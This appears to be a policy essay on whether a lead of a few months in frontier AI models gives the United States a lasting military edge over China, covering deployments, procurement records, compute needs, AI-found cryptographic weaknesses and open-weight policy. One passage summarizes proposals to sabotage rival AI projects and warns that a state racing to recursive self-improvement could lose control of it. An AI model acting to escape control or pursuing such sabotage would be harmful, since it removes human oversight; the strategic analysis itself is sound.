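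On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret and more restricted data. It is hard to tell what the companies had delivered. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the eight companies' AI had been approved for these networks, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the step as putting advanced AI directly in troops' hands. But the Department of War's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names no models and gives no dates. In July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) still described the deployment as a plan.

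Making a model available is also only the first step in putting it into use. Of the more than 3 million people eligible to use GenAI.mil, about 1.3 million had done so by May and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). They use it mainly for paperwork, logistics and planning. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, and OpenAI considers ChatGPT a poor fit for combat because the model needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. The dates in the table therefore don't measure how long it takes to build a new model into a targeting system or a weapon.

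### The dispute with Anthropic

An American company's best model may never reach American forces. In December 2025, officials said that Anthropic's Claude would soon join GenAI.mil. Anthropic then insisted on contract terms barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

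Around the end of February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its personnel to remove the company's products, including Claude, from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the designation was illegal. By then the order had been in place for about six months, roughly as long as the lag between American and Chinese models.

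The ban also reduced the lead in models that the Pentagon could use. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on more than half of Moonshot's published benchmarks, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only about a third. Moonshot chose those tests, which may favor K3, but the results suggest that a force with OpenAI's models and without Anthropic's had little or no lead over a rival using K3. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worry about such "dramatic public confrontations" with leading developers, as well as procurement that has long moved at a "glacial pace," according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

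### Chinese procurement records

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) does not announce when its units start using a model. Outsiders rely on its public purchasing notices, research papers and patents, so they usually know when a unit asked for something but not when the unit received it.

PLA researchers were working with open-weight models well before DeepSeek became famous. In November 2024, Reuters reported that a team with members from the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work. The team's paper, which described a research project, dated from June 2024, about a year or more after Meta released the underlying model.

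CSET has studied the purchasing notices most systematically. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and finds the PLA pursuing AI in every domain of war. An earlier CSET study covered 2,857 contract awards to 1,560 suppliers in the same two years, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. Both samples end about three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so they contain little evidence of how the PLA uses the models that have since brought China close to the frontier.

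Later notices name specific models. The examples below come from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and from a November 2026 investigation by two House committees, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes:

| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM | Models for a military office network |
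| March 2025 | DeepSeek | Cyber training range with "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modeling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
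| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Cyber training range with "intelligent attack" |

The PLA asked for the first of these cyber ranges within ten weeks of R1's release. If the supplier then took as long to deliver it as ChatGPT Mil took to go from announcement to launch, the PLA would have been using DeepSeek eight or nine months after R1 came out. This is a guess, because nobody outside the PLA knows whether the supplier delivered. The July 2026 notice asked for much the same thing 16 months after the first request. The first range may have worked well and led another unit to want one, or it may never have worked.

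The notices are also a tiny sample. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek over six months. The platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million over that period, so even 100 for DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen tenders that involved DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown Foundation's research.

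Public procurement notices leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important systems. They can also miss open-weight models, since a unit with suitable computers can download one for free. A small number of notices is therefore weak evidence of low use.

There is a little evidence of actual use. In May 2025, less than four months after R1's release, a senior engineer at the state-owned institute that designs the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek. A wrong answer does less immediate harm in a design office than in a command post. Cheung and Lau called military adoption "nascent" in October 2025 and found Chinese defense experts divided. Tests had shown, for example, unstable response times and overly aggressive target assignment.

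Direct contact with developers could speed up adoption, because a unit that works with a developer before a model's release could have its network and tests ready on the day the model comes out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not report what the visitors discussed.

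### What a downloaded model still needs

An armed force that downloads Kimi K3 first needs enough chips to hold it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights fill at least 18 of these chips before there is any room for users' conversations. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 would not be enough. They would easily hold the two models it named, which are at most a fortieth of K3's size. (DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, so the PLA may still have been building on Meta's work.)

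Using the model at scale takes far more chips. K3 needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, at two operations per active parameter. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed. At a tenth of that speed, each chip handles about 480 tokens a second. One run of AISI's simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens, so a force making 1,000 runs a day would need about 2,400 H100s. Agents reread much of the same text at every step, so storing the results of earlier calculations could reduce this number considerably.

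China has the capacity for that, since 2,400 H100s are only 3% of the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger. PLA suppliers can also use Huawei chips for this work, so a chip shortage should delay China's use of a model less than its training of the next one, unless a war creates far more demand than this. The United States still has the advantage, and Microsoft has installed Nvidia's H200 chips in its secret and top secret clouds, according to its *Unlocking New Possibilities*. Most smaller states would have serious difficulty getting a few thousand advanced chips.

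A force can also use a smaller model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These systems are small and specialized, and can run locally without vast computing resources. They are easier to field, but a force that chooses one gives up some of the capability that made K3 competitive.

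Open weights help the follower most with secure hosting, because a unit can copy them to an isolated network without asking the developer. The Pentagon has to negotiate access to closed models, and it lost access to one of the best in its dispute with Anthropic. China also has companies that can do the installation. Cheung and Lau found that private firms had won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts. One of these firms builds servers around Huawei chips and can work on classified projects. But the United States already has secure clouds and can add new models to them within weeks.

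Testing takes time on both sides. The side willing to accept more risk can finish sooner, but a rushed system may fail in use or attack something its commander had ruled out. Open weights let a force's own engineers examine and modify the model, but some Chinese analysts worry that openness also makes the model easier for an enemy to manipulate. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says the PLA probably fears that foreign agencies could use AI-generated material to mislead its intelligence staff. If so, the PLA has a reason to move slowly in intelligence work, one of the most obvious uses for a language model.

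The United States probably has more trained users than China for now. Almost 1.7 million people had tried GenAI.mil by July 2026, and that month an Air Force captain was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. American forces also gained experience with AI in the war with Iran. No comparable figures exist for the PLA, and many people can try a chatbot without the force reorganizing its work around it.

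### Whether the lag or fielding time matters more

For software that runs on an existing secure network, the lag in models probably affects a military lead more than the time taken to install them. The United States has shown that it can add a new model in about five weeks, so even a rival that installed models instantly could shorten a six-month lead only to about five months. This holds only if the Pentagon can use the leading model and puts it to work soon after installing it.

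The difference in fielding times is probably larger for new military systems. Suppose China is six months behind in models and needs eight and a half months to build a system around one, in line with the rough estimate for the DeepSeek cyber range. It would then field its system 14 and a half months after the American model came out. The United States would be seven and a half months ahead if it needed seven months to field its own, but seven and a half months behind if it needed 22, as it did to approve an OpenAI service for top secret work after GPT-4. American fielding times can vary by more than a year, while most direct estimates of China's lag in models fall between four and eight months.

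The premise that a rival can field a model about as fast as the leader is plausible but unproven for China. Public sources give no start date for a major PLA system and no PLA equivalent of the Pentagon's 30-day target. Most smaller states probably could not keep pace with a model as large as K3, because they would first have to find the chips, build a secure network and train people to use the model.

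## What a lead of a few months is worth to a state

The argument's last premise is that a state gains no lasting edge from having a better model in service six months before its rival, because six months is too short. Writers disagree about this partly because they have different uses of AI in mind. A model that helps staff officers write reports faster gives a state little advantage in six months, while one that could break an enemy's codes might give it a large advantage in a week.

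### Why a few months may be too few

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued for this premise in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which have many uses outside war. Stealth technology spreads slowly because it is expensive, complex and useful only to armed forces, whereas railroads spread quickly because they carried goods as well as troops. Railroads let armies move much faster, but so many countries built dense networks that none kept an advantage for long.

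Horowitz's conclusion assumes that companies drive progress in AI and that armed forces need AI close to what companies sell. If both are true, rivals will soon have systems of similar quality and may compete on quantity instead, for example by building more drones. He repeated the argument in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, where he wrote that first-mover advantages would be limited in most areas because AI is general-purpose. Scharre and Dotterrer have since applied similar reasoning to large language models.

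Events since 2018 mostly support Horowitz, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. But he also thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers, and the models near the frontier still come almost entirely from the United States and China.

The same article raises the best objection, which is that some of the most important military systems may have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. These systems also have to withstand jamming, hacking and deception. A rival can't download such a system, so it would have to steal it or work out how to build it. The leader could keep its advantage much longer than the lag between open and closed chatbots suggests.

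Defenders of the premise can reply that both the Pentagon and China's armed forces now build on commercial models, which leaves less for a rival to copy. This reply is convincing for translation, planning and intelligence work, but weak for the onboard programs that steer drones, which derive little from chatbots.

### Why a few months may be enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe two ways in which a short lead could have lasting effects. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang an AI entrepreneur.)

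A lead of a few months could matter if it gave a state a weapon so powerful that it would be needed only briefly. AI might help to build a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or sensors that reveal where its nuclear submarines are. A country hit by the cyberweapon would still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the sensors might take away that ability and could give their owner what the paper calls a strategic monopoly.

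The other is AI research done entirely by AI, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A recursion of this kind could make the lag very misleading. Suppose the leader begins one six months before the follower does, and in those six months makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If the follower then advances just as fast, it reaches every level six months after the leader. Analysts would still report a lag of six months, but the difference in capability would be ten times as large as before.

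For this to happen, AI must be able to do all of AI research, and the gains must not run out quickly. Horowitz doubted that one country could get far enough ahead to secure its position before others caught up. If the leader's progress stalled after six months, for example, the follower would catch up six months later. The leader would also need time to turn its better AI into something it could use in a war.

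Hendrycks and colleagues reply that even if recursive self-improvement isn't explosive, it might put the leader far enough ahead of rivals to dominate technologically for years. There is no sign of this in the published lag so far. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops. Many AI company leaders think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with scale.

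But Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend racing for a monopoly. They expect a rival to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce one. The rival could start by spying on the developer and quietly corrupting its training runs, then attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Burying the data center to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long. They also think that a state that started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, in which case being first would be worth nothing.

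Sabotage works as a deterrent only if the rival notices the project in time. A recursion might run in the same data centers as ordinary commercial work, and a rival with only six months to identify it could easily miss it or attack the wrong target. The paper proposes inspections to reduce this risk, some by AI systems that would reveal only whether a site was following the rules, but it calls that idea speculative.

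### Leads that the leader keeps renewing

A state can also stay ahead by replacing each advantage as it expires, as Elbaum and Anthropic hope the United States will. American models have led since 2023 even though no single advantage lasted long. Staying ahead this way gives a state a military edge only if the difference between the newest model and one six months older matters in war.

For routine work, a lead of a few months soon stops mattering. On CAISI's figures, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of succeeding at any given task. If the follower's model processes 99% of supply requests correctly, a leader's model with that advantage in odds gets 99.93% right. Both are good enough that few commanders would notice the difference.

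But in a 32-step attack like the one AISI simulated, the same difference in reliability at each step would raise the chance of finishing without error from 72% to 98%.

Contests between the two sides are different again, because no level of capability is good enough for both. Suppose two states search the same software for flaws, and whichever finds a flaw first can fix it or exploit it. If cyber capability doubles every four months, as the British government estimates, a six-month lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable. If that means it finds flaws 2.8 times as fast, it will be first to about 74% of the flaws that both can find, and the follower will be first to the rest.

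If the lag stayed at six months, the leader would therefore win most of these races. That could be decisive in a long war of attrition, in which each side keeps adapting its drones and jammers to the other's. It would help a country much less in protecting its power grid, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

The main objection is that the leader has to field each new model before it goes out of date. If the lag is six months, a force that needs seven months to put a model into service will always be using one that its rival has already matched. The early access that Elbaum proposes would help. Replacing models that quickly is plausible for software that runs on existing secure networks, but much harder for new weapons.

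### Whether wide use matters more than the lag

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology matters most. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine-based manufacturing through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding attributes much of the difference to broad training of engineers. He and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), arguing that a technology like electricity changes warfare slowly and favors countries with a strong civilian industry to draw on.

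A country with worse AI models could gain more from them than the leader does if more of its staff use them. Suppose the leader's model saves each officer who uses it 20% of their time, and the follower's saves 15%. If 30% of the leader's officers and 60% of the follower's use their country's model, the leader saves 6% of all its officers' time and the follower saves 9%.

Military history offers similar cases. In the mid-19th century, Horowitz notes, every country in Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier but used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

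Ding's evidence comes from changes that took decades, whereas a cyberattack can be over in hours. Using AI well in factories and offices would not help a country if an enemy could suddenly read its secret messages. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because companies can use a chatbot without rewiring their factories.

Supporters of Ding's view can answer that many American personnel already use the Pentagon's AI portal for office work, but changing how a force fights takes much longer than giving it access to a model. Ding's argument is therefore most convincing for a rivalry that lasts decades, and less convincing for a crisis in which one side has a capability that the other cannot yet counter.

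### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They told the US government promptly and say there is no immediate threat to the public.

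Public-key encryption lets two computers communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. It depends on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard, and *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had warned in September that AI might undermine those assumptions. Governments already planned to replace the most common systems because a future quantum computer could break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

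On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA and two other agencies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that people should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used types, are affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But as far as is publicly known, nobody has cracked them (Zvi, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

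During the exclusive period, the United States can use the discovery to protect its own systems or, if the weaknesses turn out to be practical to exploit, to read other countries' messages. These aims conflict because the post-quantum standards are public, so China can also act on a warning meant for American operators. The United States loses its chance to spy once its targets replace their encryption, which could happen before any rival model finds the same weaknesses. By issuing a public warning, the US government gave up some of that chance in return for better defense.

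Six months is also a short time to replace encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. The deadline for federal agencies is 2030, already five years earlier than it used to be. If a Chinese developer made the same discoveries six months after the announcement, in June 2027, the two companies would be almost finished, but some agencies could have about three years to go. A six-month lag could also end before June, because the American discoveries came before the announcement.

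A rule devised by the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what is at stake. If a secret has to last *x* years, and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, the secret is at risk when

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *z* is the number of years until an enemy can break the old encryption. If *z* is half a year and an agency needs three years to switch, everything it sends in the last two and a half years is readable at once. Switching faster doesn't protect older messages either. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports. Anyone who has recorded a message can keep trying to decrypt it after the sender has changed systems.

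This is good evidence that an advantage of months can have lasting effects. If a state could read ten years of a rival's recorded messages, it would keep what it learned even after the rival made the same discovery. But two companies found weaknesses independently within a short time, which suggests that others may soon do so. The joint statement says that American labs "are not the only research labs". It cites Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

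More discoveries may also follow. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. On November 30, the company disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. A leader that keeps making such discoveries could learn of each weakness months before its rival, and replacing each weakened system takes years.

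How much a country benefits then depends on how quickly its organizations can change their encryption. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal expects cloud providers to protect many small businesses but thinks small firms with critical data on their own networks will struggle. Many operators have probably put off the switch because it is expensive, disruptive and requires replacing equipment. If China replaced its encryption faster, a discovery by American companies could protect China more than it protects the United States.

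### The head start from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected companies exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model, with about 50 partners | 0 |
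| May 22 | Anthropic publishes first results | 45 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 56 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| August 27 | More than 100 companies warn of AI-enabled attacks | 142 |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. By May 22, the model had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and estimated that 6,202 of them were serious. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's first results, says that finding flaws had become much easier and that progress was limited by how quickly people could check them and write and install repairs.

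The head start was short for that work. Anthropic explains that, by convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they find it, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available if the repair comes within those 90 days. A flaw found after May 16 could therefore still have been unrepaired when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, even if everyone had met the deadline. Once a repair exists, users still have to install it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that software in critical infrastructure can go unrepaired for years or even decades, sometimes because its developer has gone out of business.

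Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that GLM-5.3 wasn't yet as good as Mythos Preview. If so, the head start lasted longer. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit a flaw that someone has already described in public.

The US armed forces were poorly placed to use the same months for attack, because the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products was in force throughout.

The lasting result was mostly better software. The repairs stay in place after the short exclusive period ends, and people in China and elsewhere, who use much of the same open-source software, can install them too. The United States became more secure, but its gain relative to its rivals was smaller, and every repair removed a flaw that its own intelligence agencies might have used.

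The work was far from finished when the head start ended. In August, the companies' open letter said there was still "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become more numerous and more complicated in the coming months, but thought defenders who acted decisively could make the digital world much more secure.

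On September 1, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers can give defenders a new head start in this way with each model. But if repairs take longer than each head start lasts, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows with every model.

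### What each argument implies for policy

Chow lists three questions for Washington: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. The answers depend partly on which of the four arguments is right.

If a lead of a few months is too short to be useful, a government should assume that its rivals will soon have equally good models. It should spend less effort on keeping models secret and more on defenses, large numbers of cheap weapons, and better ways to use the models both sides have. Horowitz warned that the United States could otherwise end up like the British navy, which pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind other navies in using it.

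If a lead of a few months can be enough, the government needs to know about important discoveries early and stop rivals from stealing them. The cryptography case is encouraging because the companies reported their findings and agreed with the government on what to disclose and when. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium, and to build data centers far from cities in case a rival attacks the centers.

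If American developers hold their lead by continually renewing it, the government should help them keep their pace and try to slow their followers. McGuire says that the United States probably can't stop distillation entirely, so it should deny China the computing power needed for the rest of training (Froman and McGuire). He cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Giving the armed forces early access to new models would also help.

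If military advantage depends mainly on how widely AI is used, then personnel training, procurement and secure networks deserve more attention than the size of the lag. The US government should also care about who uses American models abroad.

These policies are mostly compatible, and both cases support doing more of the last kind. In each case, finding the flaws took far less time than repairing them. Three more months of exclusive access would have helped the defenders. Installing repairs three months faster would also have helped, and it would protect them against flaws that a rival found first.

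### Whether to restrict open weights

The strongest reason to restrict open weights is that nobody can undo their release. A developer can monitor a closed model, ban users and strengthen its safeguards when someone gets around them. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. Defenders have until an equally capable open-weight model appears to prepare, so every month of delay helps them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure, and conclude that states should limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

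Open weights also help defenders. Hospitals and government agencies can run a model on their own networks without sending data to its developer, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions", which they said would drive innovation abroad and hand the field to China. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models or in the chips that run them. Anthropic didn't sign, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban.

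McGuire said that month that nobody in Washington was pushing for a general ban. The administration was reportedly considering a narrower ban on Chinese models such as K3. Such a ban would keep those models out of American companies but would not affect the copies that other states and armed groups already have. It could lengthen a rival's lag only indirectly, if Moonshot and others lost enough revenue to slow their research.

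A general ban on publishing American weights would do little to protect a military lead as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese, because rivals could download those instead. It would also take away the only open-weight models acceptable to the US armed forces and to allies that refuse to use Chinese ones.

The case for restrictions is much stronger when a release would give attackers something new. The test should be whether the model is clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download, especially for hacking or making biological weapons. An American model that is clearly more dangerous could stay closed, or its developer could delay releasing the weights while defenders used the model to repair software. The two-week delay that Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3 would be too short for that, since software makers usually get up to 90 days to fix a single flaw before it is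 made public.

Such a rule would protect defenders for long only if Chinese developers did something similar. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and the policy DeepSeek briefly published suggest that some of them see the same danger, and China's government has its own reasons to keep powerful hacking tools from spreading. An agreement limited to hacking capabilities would be easier to reach than one on open weights in general. It would do little to preserve an American lead over China, because each government could still use the models its companies held back. But it would give both countries more time to protect themselves from everyone else.
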